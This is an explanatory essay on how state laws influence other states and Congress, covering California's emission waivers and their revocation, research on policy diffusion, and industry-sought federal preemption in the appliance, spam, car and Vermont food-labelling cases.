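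Shipping companies have found an even cheaper way to limit compliance to California. The state requires certain ships at its ports, including cargo and cruise ships, either to turn off their diesel engines and plug in to electrical power or to capture the pollution from their smokestacks. The rule has worked well locally, and the state's air regulator says that smog-forming emissions from the types of ship first covered have fallen by 80 per cent. But most ships at the Port of Long Beach have so far relied on pollution-capturing barges, according to LAist's *Senate votes to revoke California rule that cuts pollution from ships* (2026). Because the equipment is on the barge, a ship can leave California no cleaner than it arrived, and the shipping company has no equipment of its own to use in other ports.

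### How federal standards came to match

California's car emission rules had more effect on federal law than on what carmakers chose to sell in other states. The D.C. Circuit found in 1979 that the first federal emission standards were "largely borrowed from California". In 1988 California began requiring on-board diagnostics, the systems that warn a driver when emission controls fail. Congress required them nationwide two years later.

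In 2002 California passed the first US law on greenhouse gases from cars. Its 2004 standards required carmakers to cut average emissions from new vehicles by about 30 per cent from 2002 levels by 2016, according to ACEEE's *State and Local Policy Database*. The EPA granted a waiver for them in July 2009. In April 2010 federal regulators issued national standards for the 2012 to 2016 model years, and California amended its own rules so that carmakers could comply by meeting the federal ones. State and federal regulators then coordinated on standards for 2017 to 2025, according to TransportPolicy.net's *California*.

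The evidence that California caused the change is stronger for the early standards, because a court found that federal regulators had borrowed them. The greenhouse gas standards also had a separate legal cause. The Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that the EPA had the power to regulate these gases. In December 2009 the EPA found that they endangered the public, and the Clean Air Act then required it to set vehicle standards regardless of what California had done. California probably influenced the content and timing of those standards, since federal regulators had a detailed state programme to work from.

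### Losing the permission

In September 2019, the Trump administration's EPA withdrew the parts of a 2013 waiver that let California enforce its own greenhouse gas standards for cars and its requirements for zero-emission vehicles. Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen still agreed with California to keep cutting emissions. They had already invested in updating their fleets, and demand for electric cars was growing. A company saves less by returning to a laxer standard once it has paid to meet a stricter one. The EPA restored the full waiver in 2022.

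In 2025 opponents of the waivers turned to the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets Congress cancel new agency rules. Senators cannot filibuster a resolution under this law, so it needs a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The law covers general rules, but the EPA had always classed a California waiver as an order, meaning a decision on one applicant's request. In February 2025 the agency reclassified three waivers as rules and sent them to Congress.

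The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on what the law covers, concluded that waivers were not rules, and the Senate's parliamentarian agreed. The Senate's Republican leaders used a procedural vote in May to let the resolutions go ahead anyway, and the Senate then narrowly passed all three. Trump signed them on 12 June 2025.

One resolution cancelled the waiver for California's newest car standards, Advanced Clean Cars II. The standards required at least 68 per cent of new cars sold to be zero-emission by 2030 and 100 per cent by 2035, according to ICCT's *Benefits of adopting California's Advanced Clean Cars II standards*. The other two waivers covered rules for heavier vehicles, including one on sales of zero-emission trucks. The 1996 law also forbids an agency to reissue a cancelled rule in "substantially the same form" unless Congress passes a new law allowing it.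 A future EPA therefore can't restore these waivers by itself, the way it restored the 2013 one.

Carmakers can now certify their vehicles to federal standards instead of California's, according to a November 2025 letter from their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025). The association still wanted California to clarify that companies following its new emergency rules would not face enforcement action.

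California and ten other states sued on the day Trump signed the resolutions. They argue that the EPA had no authority to reclassify the waivers and that the resolutions violate the separation of powers and federalism. In a brief summarised in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *California v. United States*, the business lobby replies that courts cannot hear a claim that Congress broke the Congressional Review Act when it passed a law. At a hearing in February 2026, Judge Haywood Gilliam suggested that California's argument was legally untested, but he also saw "some irregularity" in how Congress had acted (Vadum 2026, *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress*). The rulings listed in the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States* mostly concern who may join the case. By late October the court had not decided whether the resolutions were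 lawful, so the three waivers remain cancelled.

In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, the oldest from 2009, and two more in July. Reichmuth (2026) points out in *Why the EPA Is Attacking California's Clean Car Standards (Again)* that carmakers were already complying with the older car standards. Reichmuth, who works for an advocacy group that supports the standards, thinks the EPA targeted them because California could fall back on them after losing the newer ones. National standards once matched California's, but if Congress cancelled those waivers too, carmakers would face no federal or state limits on greenhouse gases from tailpipes, according to Guillén (2026) in *EPA sends more California waivers to the GOP buzzsaw*.

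California sued again to stop the EPA before Congress could act on the four waivers. On 2 September, Judge Howell issued a preliminary ruling for the state and required the agency to treat the waivers as orders again (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). The Trump administration has asked the D.C. Circuit to reverse the ruling, arguing that the judge intruded on Congress's authority (Goldberg, 2026, *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ*). Oil and gas groups have made a similar appeal (Setty, 2026, *Fuel Groups Say Courts Must Stay Out Of Calif. Waiver Fight*). Congress has also voted to revoke California's rule on ships in port. The House voted in September and the Senate on 3 December, by 52 votes to 46. The president must now decide whether to approve the repeal.

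Opponents in Congress have so far failed to override California's pork law, Proposition 12, partly because the state needed no federal permission to pass it. To override it, Congress would have to pass an ordinary bill. California's car standards depend on a federal waiver, which gave opponents more ways to attack them. The EPA could withdraw the waiver, as it did in 2019, or Congress could cancel it by a simple majority if senators were willing to treat it as a rule. But without the waiver, California could not have enforced its own standards for new cars after 1967.

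Companies may keep following a standard for a while after the state loses permission to enforce it, as the five carmakers did. But those carmakers had already paid for much of the technology they needed, whereas the rules that Congress blocked in 2025 would have required far more electric vehicles in later years. California has also tried to use an agreement with heavy-truck makers to hold them to its stricter standards. In October 2026 the Trump administration asked a federal judge to strike down those efforts, arguing that only the federal government may set vehicle emission standards (Chiem (2026), in *Feds Say Calif. 'Clean Trucks' Pact Usurps Emissions Rules*).

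## Do other states and Congress copy early adopters?

Seventeen states copied at least some of California's car standards, under a federal statute that allowed only exact copies. Most state laws carry no such restriction, so legislators elsewhere can copy, change or ignore them. *Policy diffusion* occurs when one government's adoption of a policy makes another government more likely to adopt it. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) opens with the best-known statement of the idea, Justice Louis Brandeis's 1932 remark that a "single courageous State" could serve as a laboratory for the rest of the country.

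Policies spread in at least four ways, and *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) found evidence of all four in the smoking rules of the 675 largest US cities. Officials may *learn* from an earlier adopter by seeing that its policy worked or that voters liked it. *Competition* makes them watch their neighbours, because a city that bans smoking in restaurants may lose diners to the next town until that town has a ban too. *Imitation* means copying a larger or more admired government without checking the results. *Coercion* means that a higher level of government pressures a lower one, as when Congress tied highway money to states' drinking ages.

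### The yearly chance of adoption

Researchers usually measure diffusion with *event history analysis*, which estimates the chance that a state adopts a law in a given year. The data have one row for each state in each year, with a 0 until the state adopts the law and a 1 in the year it does. The state then drops out of the data. A statistical model estimates how the yearly chance of adoption changes with the number of neighbours that already have the law, holding constant other possible influences, such as the state's ideology and its lobby groups.

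In Shipan and Volden (2006), *Bottom-Up Federalism*, which covers three kinds of state smoking law from 1975 to 2000, the model has this form, where *p* is the yearly chance of adoption:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 1.86 × (share of neighbours with the law) + other terms

The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds of adoption. If a state has four neighbours and one more of them adopts, the share of neighbours that have adopted rises by 0.25, which multiplies the odds by e^(1.86 × 0.25), or about 1.59. A state with a 3 per cent chance of adopting each year would then have a chance of about 4.7 per cent, and its chance of adopting within ten years would rise from 26 to 38 per cent.

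### When local laws hold back a wider one

Shipan and Volden mainly wanted to know whether city smoking laws made state laws more or less likely. City laws might *snowball*, by showing state legislators that restaurants survive a ban, or by giving restaurant owners in strict cities a reason to want the same rule for their competitors. But they might also act as a *pressure valve*, because the people who cared most about smoke would win in their own cities and stop lobbying the state.

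Across all the states together, city rules had no clear effect. The average hid two opposite effects, which depended on how professional the state legislature was, meaning how well it paid its members, how many staff it had and how long it sat. The estimates for restaurant laws show the difference:

| Legislators' yearly salary | Chance of a state law each year, with no city rules | The same chance, with city rules covering half the population |
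|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | Near zero |
| $35,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| $70,000 | Under 2% | Over 16% |

A full-time legislator with staff can study what the cities did and build a career on taking it statewide, while a part-time legislator can treat the problem as solved. Shipan and Volden estimate that in just over half the states, local laws did more to relieve pressure for a state law (the "pressure valve") than to build momentum for one (the "snowball"). Influential health groups in the state capital also made a snowball more likely, but when Shipan and Volden analyzed the three kinds of law separately, this result was statistically clear only for limits on selling cigarettes outside their original packs.

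Congress is a very professional legislature, so the same reasoning would predict that state laws make a federal law more likely. But Shipan and Volden didn't test that, and strict laws in a few large states could also satisfy the people who would otherwise have pressed Congress for a federal one.

### Copying along party lines

In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) traced 602 laws through the 48 contiguous states from the 1950s to 2020. They measured whether a law's earlier adopters were a state's neighbours, had a similar population and economy, voted similarly, or had the same party in power. Geography predicted adoption best until the 1990s, while party control predicted it best in the 2010s. On a common scale for the 2010s, party control scored 0.64 for states where one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers, compared with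 0.48 for similar voting and 0.42 for geography.

DellaVigna and Kim also simulated how a law would spread if California passed it in 2000. Under the patterns of the 1990s, it spreads through the West and to some similar states further away, such as Florida. Under the patterns of the 2010s, it spreads to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, while nearby Utah and Arizona become less likely to adopt it.

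Voters' opinions don't seem to explain the change. When the two economists controlled for how similar voters' policy views were, the estimated effect of party control hardly changed. They also tracked states that switched from divided to one-party government. From 1990 to 2020, the switch raised the yearly chance of passing a law that leaned towards the new ruling party by about 2 percentage points, compared with laws that leaned the other way, which is a large increase when the typical chance is about 5 per cent. They found no such effect before 1990. The political scientist Jacob Grumbach describes a similar pattern in an interview with the Niskanen Center, saying that states copy policies that won elections, but only from states run by the same party.

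State laws now spread faster than they used to. More of them reach between 11 and 20 states in their first ten years, but the share that gets past 20 hasn't grown. A law that appeals to only one party eventually runs out of states willing to adopt it, and it is also unlikely to get 60 votes in the US Senate.

### Influence or a common cause

None of these patterns proves that one state copied another, and DellaVigna and Kim don't claim otherwise. As with the early state lotteries, two neighbouring states may have had the same needs, or the same lobbyist may have visited both capitals. A model can control only for the shared causes that researchers have measured.

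Organised groups make it harder to tell whether one state copied another. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group, gives friendly legislators model bills to introduce in their own states. Two states may therefore pass nearly the same law without either paying attention to the other. This counts as diffusion only if the first state's adoption helped persuade the second, for instance because the group could point to it.

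Debate in Congress can also be the common cause of state and federal laws. It may prompt several states to act before Congress finishes its own bill, making it look as if the states had led. Shipan, Volden and a colleague concluded that congressional hearings and bills can make states more likely to act, according to the USC Bedrosian Center's summary, *Are States the Little Engines that Could?* In states with less professional legislatures and weaker health lobbies, though, national debate made a state law less likely, perhaps because legislators hoped that Congress would deal with the issue.

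People remember the laws that spread. Governing's *State Laboratories and National Policy Reforms* observes that most bold proposals in Washington began in several states. That may well be true, but it is little evidence of what happens to a typical state law. Suppose the states try 1,000 new policies and Congress adopts 20 of them. Although all 20 federal laws began in the states, a new state policy had only a 2 per cent chance of becoming federal law.

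The failures are easy to miss because most of them are bills that never passed. *AI Watermarking* (2026) counted 32 state bills and ten federal bills on labelling or tracing AI-generated content. Six of the state bills became law, and none of the federal ones did. Even careful research can leave out some failures. DellaVigna and Kim excluded laws with fewer than five adopters from their main model, so its estimates describe how a law spreads once it has started to spread.

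### Evidence that can tell them apart

Copied wording is probably the easiest evidence to collect. Researchers use software to find passages that a model bill shares with a large set of state bills, a method described in *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025). Two drafters rarely write the same ten words in a row by chance, so long matches show that the documents are connected, but not who copied whom. For example, *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) identifies copied text that appears in West Virginia's guidance for schools, Utah's guidance and a template from the group TeachAI. One state may have copied the other, or both may have used the template. Dates and early drafts can sometimes show which happened.

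Another way to test for federal influence is to check whether laws that the federal pressure did not target also changed. In 1992 Congress threatened to withhold some health funding from states that failed to keep cigarettes from people under 18. In Shipan and Volden's data, the odds that a state would restrict the sale of cigarettes outside their original pack then tripled, but laws on smoking in restaurants and government buildings became no more likely. A general turn against smoking should have made all three kinds of law more likely, so the funding threat is the better explanation, although a new national worry about children smoking would also fit.

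Television markets cross state lines, so some legislators represent voters who get their news from the state next door. *Exposure to Neighbor Adoptions, Agenda Setting Behavior, and Policy Diffusion* uses this overlap as something close to a natural experiment. For 13 criminal justice policies, it compares legislators whose districts would have heard about a neighbouring state's new law with colleagues whose districts would not. Both groups sit in the same chamber and face the same state budget, so if only the exposed legislators take up the issue, the neighbour's law probably prompted them.

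Court rulings can also help show whether states copy one another. When a federal appeals court strikes down one state's statute, the ruling doesn't change the problem the statute addressed. If other states then lose interest in passing a similar law, they were presumably paying attention to that statute. Hinkle (2015) found that such rulings changed both whether other states adopted a law and how much of its text they borrowed.

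Drafters can also say in testimony or a committee report which state law they worked from. This is good evidence of what they had read but weaker evidence of why they acted, since a legislator may cite a popular state law to justify a decision already made.

### From the states to Congress

Two of the four routes hardly apply to Congress, since states can't coerce it and it doesn't lose shoppers or taxpayers to them. That leaves learning and imitation, which researchers have studied much less for Congress than for the states. In 2006 Shipan and Volden cited only two studies of policies moving up from the states to the federal government: Keith Boeckelman's 1992 study of state influence on federal adoptions and Karen Mossberger's 1999 study of enterprise zones. In *Policy Attention in State and Nation* (2008), Lowery, Gray and Baumgartner described the results of such work as somewhat mixed.

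In a 2001 dissertation cited by Lowery and colleagues, Stacey Hecht found that the national government later adopted nearly 60 per cent of the states' welfare experiments from 1978 to 1996. Hecht started from the experiments and not from the federal law, so the figure also accounts for the experiments that the national government did not adopt. But the federal government helped to fund the program in which states ran these experiments, so Congress had more reason to copy them than it has to copy most state laws.

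Connor and Clauset (2018), in *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law*, found a similar share in a broader count. Of 170 policies that began in the states, 81, or 48 per cent, later became national. They counted court rulings and executive orders as well as acts of Congress, and they did not test whether the states had caused the federal action. They took their policies from earlier researchers' data sets, which probably leave out many laws that did not spread.

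They then tried to predict which policies would succeed, using 40 characteristics such as the subject of the law and the wealth, size and ideology of the states that started it. Their best model was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for guessing that every policy would fail. So they could detect little advantage for a law from California or another well-known innovator.

They also found no tipping point in the number of states. The number that had a policy before it became national was spread almost evenly between 1 and 50, so the average of 24.8 does not show that Congress waits for half the country. Among policies that eventually became national, the pace of state adoption helped them forecast roughly when some well-known ones would do so. The timing can also depend on Congress passing a large bill on the subject. Of 14 health policies that began in the states after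 1980, nine became national, five of them in the Affordable Care Act of 2010 and four in a single 1996 statute.

Lowery and colleagues studied an earlier stage, when Congress decides which subjects to discuss. They compared the number of bills that state legislatures introduced in 12 policy areas in the late 1990s with the number of congressional hearings in the same areas. If both levels were reacting to the same problems, bills and hearings should have risen together. If Congress was following the states, hearings should have risen a year later, and if it was leaving the issues to the states, hearings should have fallen. None of these patterns was statistically significant, even when they gave more weight to states with larger economies. They reached the same conclusion in a 2011 journal article.

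This null result doesn't show that Congress ignores the states. The sample was small, with at most 48 observations, and the test could only detect a response within about a year. It also counted bills without regard to their content, so it would have missed the effect of one influential law among thousands of others. However, the same team had found with similar data that congressional hearings affected how many bills the states introduced. An early version of that work, *Federal Policy Activity and the Mobilization of State Lobbying Organizations* (Baumgartner, Gray and Lowery, 2007), linked federal activity to lobbying in the states. Political scientists still disagree about whether attention to an issue spreads from the states to Congress.

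State laws may affect how Congress debates a subject more than what it passes. A similar pattern appears between states. *Policy Diffusion*, a study of the stage at which politicians define an issue, found that earlier smoking bans elsewhere predicted some of the terms people in a state used to describe such restrictions.

Karch and Rosenthal (2016), in *Vertical Diffusion and the Shifting Politics of Electronic Commerce*, followed a long campaign over sales tax on internet purchases. At the time, a state could make a retailer collect its sales tax only if the retailer had a physical presence in the state. Some states passed "Amazon laws" that broadened the definition of presence. The Tax Foundation, which opposed these laws, told Congress that they raised no extra revenue and that local retailers had pushed for them, partly to send Congress a message.

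Karch and Rosenthal found that the state laws shaped the options that members of Congress considered and the arguments they used, but had a less consistent effect on which bills they sponsored. The effect faded as bills moved through Congress. In 2013 the Senate passed a bill that would have let states tax remote sellers if the states simplified their tax rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taxation of Internet Sales and Access* (2014), but it never became law.

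The states eventually won in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), a case about one state's tax law, when the Supreme Court dropped the physical-presence rule nationwide. Members of Congress from both parties then introduced a bill to spare small online sellers from collecting other states' taxes (WisPolitics, *U.S. Rep. Sensenbrenner leads bipartisan effort to ease online sales tax concerns*). The sellers had complained that they could not keep up with so many states' rules.

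## Why industries ask for a national law, and what that law then says

Large industries ask Congress to protect them from differing state rules, as small online sellers did after *Wayfair*. Some request a federal rule they had opposed for years. An industry engages in *defensive preemption* when it supports a federal law to displace state laws that are strict or that conflict with each other.

Elliott, Ackerman and Millian made the argument in 1985, in an article about the first major federal air pollution laws. They doubted that Congress's good intentions fully explained those laws. Carmakers and the soft-coal industry had faced state laws that were inconsistent and getting stricter, and both came to want uniform federal standards that would override them. DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and form of federal regulation*, named the theory and added that state laws also leave supporters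 of regulation dissatisfied, because a few states can't solve a national problem. Industry and supporters of regulation then both ask Congress to act, though they want different laws.

A company judges a federal bill against what happens if Congress does nothing. Before any state has passed a law, inaction by Congress costs the company nothing, so almost any federal rule looks worse. Once several states have passed laws, the company must comply with all of them if Congress doesn't act, and a moderate federal rule may be cheaper.

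Karapin and Vogel (2023) point out in *Federal Climate Policy Successes* that most state climate policies, such as renewable energy mandates, mainly affect companies inside the state. State rules about products affect every manufacturer that sells there, so they give a national industry more reason to ask for a federal law.

### A bargaining example

Suppose a state with 30 per cent of the country's customers passes a strict rule that would cost the industry $100 million a year to follow nationwide. (All numbers here are invented.) Following it in that state alone would then cost $30 million a year, and keeping a separate version of the product for the state would cost another $20 million. If Congress does nothing, the industry pays $50 million a year.

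Congress now considers a federal law that would replace the state's. On a scale of strictness from 0 upwards, the state's rule scores 100, and each point of the federal law would cost the industry $1 million a year. The strictest federal law the industry would accept scores 50.

The state rule's supporters want to protect people throughout the country. Suppose they value a rule of strictness 100 that covers 30 per cent of customers as highly as a rule of strictness 30 that covers everyone. The weakest federal law they would accept then has a strictness of 30. Both sides prefer any federal law with a strictness between 30 and 50 to no federal law.

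The range is 20 points wide because duplication costs $20 million. A single federal rule saves that money, and the two sides are bargaining over how to share the gain. Another state's law changes the range:

| State laws | Cost of the state rules | Cost of duplication | Weakest law supporters accept | Strictest law industry accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | Just above 0 | 0 |
| One state, 30% of customers | $30m | $20m | 30 | 50 |
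| A second state, with 20%, copies the rule exactly | $50m | $20m | 50 | 70 |
| The second state writes a conflicting rule instead | $50m | $35m | 50 | 85 |

When a second jurisdiction copies a strict rule exactly, the rules an industry faces become stricter overall but no more varied. If it instead adopts a conflicting rule of similar strictness, the rules also become more varied, because the industry now has to make a third version of its product.

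A federal law scoring 40 would be a fair bargain in the one-state case. It is less than half as strict as the state's rule but gives more protection in total because it covers everyone. However, the first state's residents end up with less protection than they had.

The federal law can also be stricter than the original state rule. An industry facing a single state rule would never accept a federal score above 100, because it could follow the state rule everywhere for $100 million. When state rules conflict, there may be no single version that satisfies them all. If conflicting rules covered 80 per cent of customers and duplication cost $35 million, the industry would accept a score of up to 115.

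These ranges depend on three assumptions:

- **The federal law is a ceiling.** A floor would leave the state's rule and most of the duplication in place. With a floor of 40, the industry would pay another $28 million for the 70 per cent of customers elsewhere, so it would rather have no federal law.
- **Each side can block a bill.** If the industry's allies can pass one alone, they can choose a score of zero, which bans state rules and puts nothing in their place. If the supporters have the votes, they can ignore the industry's limit.
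- **The state law is certain to apply.** If companies think a court is as likely as not to strike it down, their expected cost halves to $25 million, and so does the strictest federal law they would accept.

### Vermont's food labels

Vermont, which has about one in 500 of the US population, passed a law in 2014 requiring packaged food made with genetic engineering to say so in words on the label from 1 July 2016. As the bill passed, the Grocery Manufacturers Association urged legislators to back a federal alternative, as Gerrard reported in the trade magazine *Food Engineering*. Connecticut and Maine had also passed labelling laws, but theirs would take effect only if enough nearby states did the same.

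The industry first sought a federal law that would bar state labelling laws without requiring any federal label. The House passed such a bill in 2015, according to the legal site LexBlog. In March 2016 a Senate bill for voluntary labels got 48 of the 60 votes it needed to advance. Two days later General Mills announced that it would put Vermont's wording on its products nationwide, because labelling for one state alone would be too expensive.

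Vermont's law took effect on schedule. On 7 July the Senate passed a compromise with mandatory disclosure, by 63 votes to 30, and the House followed a week later by 306 to 117, according to Mondaq's *President Signs Federal GMO Food Labeling Bill*. President Obama signed it on 29 July, when Vermont's rule had been in force for four weeks. The statute, the U.S. Congress's *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2016), differs from Vermont's law in most of the details that matter to a shopper:

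| | Vermont | Federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Form of disclosure | Words on the package | Words, a symbol or a digital link, as the manufacturer chooses |
| Refined ingredients, such as sugar from modified beets | Covered | Exempt under the 2018 regulations if the modified material is undetectable |
| Penalties | Up to $1,000 a day for each product | No fines or recalls |
| Compliance required from | July 2016 | January 2022 |

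Faegre Drinker's *Congress Passes GE Labeling Bill, President Obama Expected to Sign Bill* called the manufacturer's choice of format a significant departure from both Vermont's standard and earlier federal bills. The only wording required beside a digital link is an instruction to scan for "more food information", so a shopper without a phone might not learn that the link is about genetic engineering.

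Congress also blocked the state laws years before it required anything of companies. The override took effect immediately, according to the bill report by the Senate Committee on Agriculture, Nutrition, and Forestry, *S. 2609, Related to Roberts Senate Amendment #4935 to S. 764* (2016). States may still have their own disclosure rules for foods that the federal standard covers, but only if those rules are identical to the federal ones.

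The bargaining example helps explain why a state as small as Vermont produced a national law, and why that law was weak. Complying inside Vermont cost companies very little, but keeping Vermont's packages separate in a national distribution system was expensive. When nearly all of the cost comes from duplication, the bargaining range starts close to zero. Supporters of labelling had little to lose by accepting a weak national rule because the Vermont rule they were giving up covered so few people, but they had enough votes in the Senate to insist on some mandatory disclosure.

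The courts have since made the law somewhat stricter. Congress had told the Department of Agriculture to study whether shoppers could use digital links, and to add other options if they could not. A 2017 study found that they couldn't under ordinary shopping conditions. The department responded by letting companies invite shoppers to send a text message. Grocery retailers and campaign groups sued in 2020, and in October 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against the exemption for refined foods and against both digital options (Hightower, 2026, *9th Circuit Court tells USDA's Agricultural Marketing Service to rework bioengineered food*).

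In August 2026 the trial court set 1 January 2028 as the date when all three provisions lapse. Their lapse may change less than the campaigners hoped. Wiley Rein's *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the appeals court also said the department could set a minimum amount of modified material below which a food needs no disclosure, and that government lawyers described their mistake as close to "technical" and said the department could adopt the same rule again. There is a strong possibility that the exemption will return on this new legal basis, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Sets January 2028 Deadline For Changes To Key Elements*. A new study could also find that shoppers can now use the digital links.

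### California's spam law

In September 2003 California passed a law against sending advertising e-mail to people who had neither asked for it nor done business with the sender. This is an *opt-in* rule, because the sender needs permission first. Recipients could sue for $1,000 a message. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2004.

President Bush signed the federal CAN-SPAM Act on 16 December 2003, and it took effect on the day California's rule would have. Under this *opt-out* law, a company may e-mail anyone until that person objects, and then has ten business days to stop. Messages must include a working way to opt out and a postal address, and may not carry false sender details or misleading subject lines. Federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers can sue under the Act, but ordinary recipients can't. The Act overrides state laws on commercial e-mail except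 for the parts that prohibit falsehood or deception, so California's opt-in rule never applied.

The Act gave some protection to people in states that had no spam law and added criminal penalties for some kinds of fraud. But on the main question, Congress chose the weaker rule, which lets companies send marketing email without first getting permission.

The theory fits the industry's motive well. An e-mail address doesn't show which state its owner lives in, so a careful company would have had to assume that anyone might live in California. Congress gave this reason in the Act, writing that state laws "impose different standards and requirements" and that businesses struggle to know which ones apply.

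But the industry had changed its position before California acted. The Direct Marketing Association came out in favour of a federal spam law in 2002, when many states already had weaker laws. California's law can't have first persuaded marketers to want a federal law, though it probably made the matter urgent, and it gave them a strong reason to insist on a ceiling.

Companies that could not tell Californians from anyone else might have accepted a fairly strict federal rule to avoid California's. They didn't have to, because nobody in Congress insisted on one. The Senate passed its version 97 to 0 in October 2003, and the House passed the bill 392 to 5 in November. Vermont is a much smaller state, but its allies had far more success in 2016 because enough senators refused to pass a bill without mandatory disclosure.

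### The 2009 agreement on cars

California adopted greenhouse gas standards for cars in 2004, and they led to a much stronger national rule. According to Karapin and Vogel, fourteen other states announced they would follow the standards, which would have put about 40 per cent of new car sales under California's rules. California still needed a federal waiver, which the Bush administration had refused and the Obama administration was about to grant.

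President Obama announced a deal in May 2009 in which the carmakers accepted national standards close to California's and dropped their lawsuits against the states. Karapin and Vogel describe it as nationalising California's standards and suspending the state programme indefinitely.

California's limits began with the 2009 model year and the national ones with 2012, though they reached about the same level by 2016. Unlike California's, the national rules set a separate target for each size of vehicle, so a carmaker that switched to selling larger cars had an easier average target to meet. Karapin and Vogel say this weakened the standards in practice.

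Even so, the agreement went well beyond what Congress had chosen. A 2007 law had required new vehicles to average at least 35 miles per gallon by 2020, while the 2009 deal aimed for the equivalent of 35.5 by 2016. This is fairly good evidence that the states affected what the national rule said, since the 2007 law already reflected high petrol prices and worries about imported oil.

The carmakers were also in an unusually weak position. General Motors and Chrysler depended on federal rescue money, and after *Massachusetts v. EPA* some federal limit was likely anyway. In that position, an industry may accept a strict rule to influence its details, even without a conflict among state laws.

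### Why some national rules came out stronger

Household appliances are a second case that produced a strong national law. The industry opposed federal efficiency standards in the 1970s. By the late 1980s, six states, led by California, had standards for at least one appliance, and several more were about to adopt them. Manufacturers then agreed to support federal standards in exchange for limits on state regulation. The resulting 1987 law covered twelve household appliances, and at least one state had already regulated each of them.

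| | States behind the rule | State rule in force? | Who could block a weak federal rule? | Result | States' powers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliances, 1987 | Six, with more coming | Yes | Supporters in Congress, helped by a lawsuit | Binding standards | Mostly displaced |
| Spam, 2003 | California, with weaker laws in many other states | No | Nobody tried | Weaker than California's | Fraud and deception only |
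| Cars, 2009 | California and 14 others | Awaiting a waiver | California and the White House | Close to California's | Kept but suspended |
| Food labels, 2016 | Vermont, with two states waiting | Yes, for four weeks | A minority of senators | Mandatory but weaker than Vermont's | Identical rules only |

In the cases with strong outcomes, several states backed similar rules. The number of state laws doesn't explain this, since many states had spam laws in 2003 and the outcome was not strong. The share of the market facing a strict rule seems to have mattered more. Fifteen states shared one car standard, so carmakers faced the prospect of something close to California's rule on two-fifths of their sales.

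The strictness of the national law did not depend closely on whether the state law was already in force. Vermont's law was in force and the federal version was still weaker, while the national car standards nearly matched California's even though California's were not fully in effect. A start date puts pressure on companies, as General Mills's decision showed, but it also pushes Congress to pass something quickly, which can favour whichever side has a bill ready.

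Control over the federal decision explains more. In 2009 the administration could act under the Clean Air Act without a new act of Congress, and the carmakers needed California's consent to be rid of the state programme. In 2003 and 2016 the industries seeking a national law needed only a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate and a president willing to sign, and the state whose law was at stake had no formal say.

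In both strong cases, the industry expected federal regulation even if Congress did nothing, a cause that the theory leaves out. Before the 1987 appliance law, an environmental group had successfully sued the Energy Department for refusing to issue standards that Congress had ordered in 1978. Before the car deal, the Supreme Court had ruled on greenhouse gases. Both industries were therefore trying to escape an unfavourable agency rule as well as the state laws. No such federal rule was coming for spam or food labels. With only four cases, it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the states and how much from the courts.

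Whether a national rule set a floor or a ceiling mattered most in later years. The 2009 agreement worked much like a floor because it left California's legal powers intact, though the state had promised not to exceed the national standard for a while. When the Trump administration cut the required annual improvement in fuel economy from 5 per cent to 1.5 per cent, California could still negotiate 3.7 per cent with five carmakers. Vermont had no comparable option when it disliked the federal labelling rules.

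Industry support doesn't guarantee a federal law. DeShazo and Freeman expected in 2007 that Congress would soon pass climate legislation with a *cap-and-trade* system, which limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits. State programmes were multiplying, and both industry and environmental groups were asking for federal action. The House passed such a bill in 2009, but the Senate never did. Research that Karapin and Vogel cite suggests that many of the companies supporting the bill had preferred no law, and backed it only when they thought a law was coming. Their support was therefore likely to disappear once the bill ran into trouble.

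*A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* instead argues that climate legislation failed because most states expected to lose from it in the short and medium term. By contrast, it argues, the older industrial states wanted federal air pollution standards in the late twentieth century because the standards would also bind their less developed competitors. This explanation fits the Senate's role better than defensive preemption does, since senators represent states, and an industry's wish for uniform rules may not outweigh the losses to a senator's own voters.

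### The risk of a weak national rule

Critics of state action can argue that a strict state law sometimes leaves its supporters worse off than if they had waited. The law alarms an industry, which then gets a weak federal law that bars stricter state laws. The spam case supports this argument. Canada brought in an opt-in law in 2014, but no US state can do the same, and Congress has kept the opt-out rule for 23 years.

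Fuel economy rules show how long a federal ceiling can last. In 1975, mainly because of the oil embargo, Congress passed a law that created federal fuel economy standards and barred states from setting their own. The federal standard for passenger cars did not rise between 1985 and 2010. California eventually got around the ban by regulating greenhouse gases instead, and carmakers used the ban to challenge those regulations in court.

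A ceiling also removes the industry's reason to negotiate. According to Karapin and Vogel, appliance makers have resisted rules for new products less than tougher standards for products already under federal rules, partly because a new federal rule frees them from existing state ones.

The main reply is that a weak national rule may still be better than what would otherwise have existed. Before Vermont acted, no state had a mandatory label in force for genetically engineered food in general. The federal law replaced the rule covering about 625,000 Vermonters with a weaker one that also covered more than 300 million other people. Whether that was a good trade depends on how many more states would have followed Vermont. A committee of New York's legislature was advancing a similar bill in 2014, but Connecticut and Maine had written their laws to take effect only if other states passed similar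 ones, which suggests that few states wanted to go first.

Supporters can also bargain over the ceiling. The 1987 appliance law required regular reviews of its standards, and Congress strengthened that requirement in 2007. The 2009 climate bill would have suspended state cap-and-trade programmes for only five years, although it would have let companies offset so much of their emissions that they might not have had to cut them for eighteen years. When Congress set a ceiling on vehicle emissions in 1967, it gave California a waiver. Each concession required allies in Washington with enough votes to hold up the bill, and California's opt-in rule lacked such allies in 2003.

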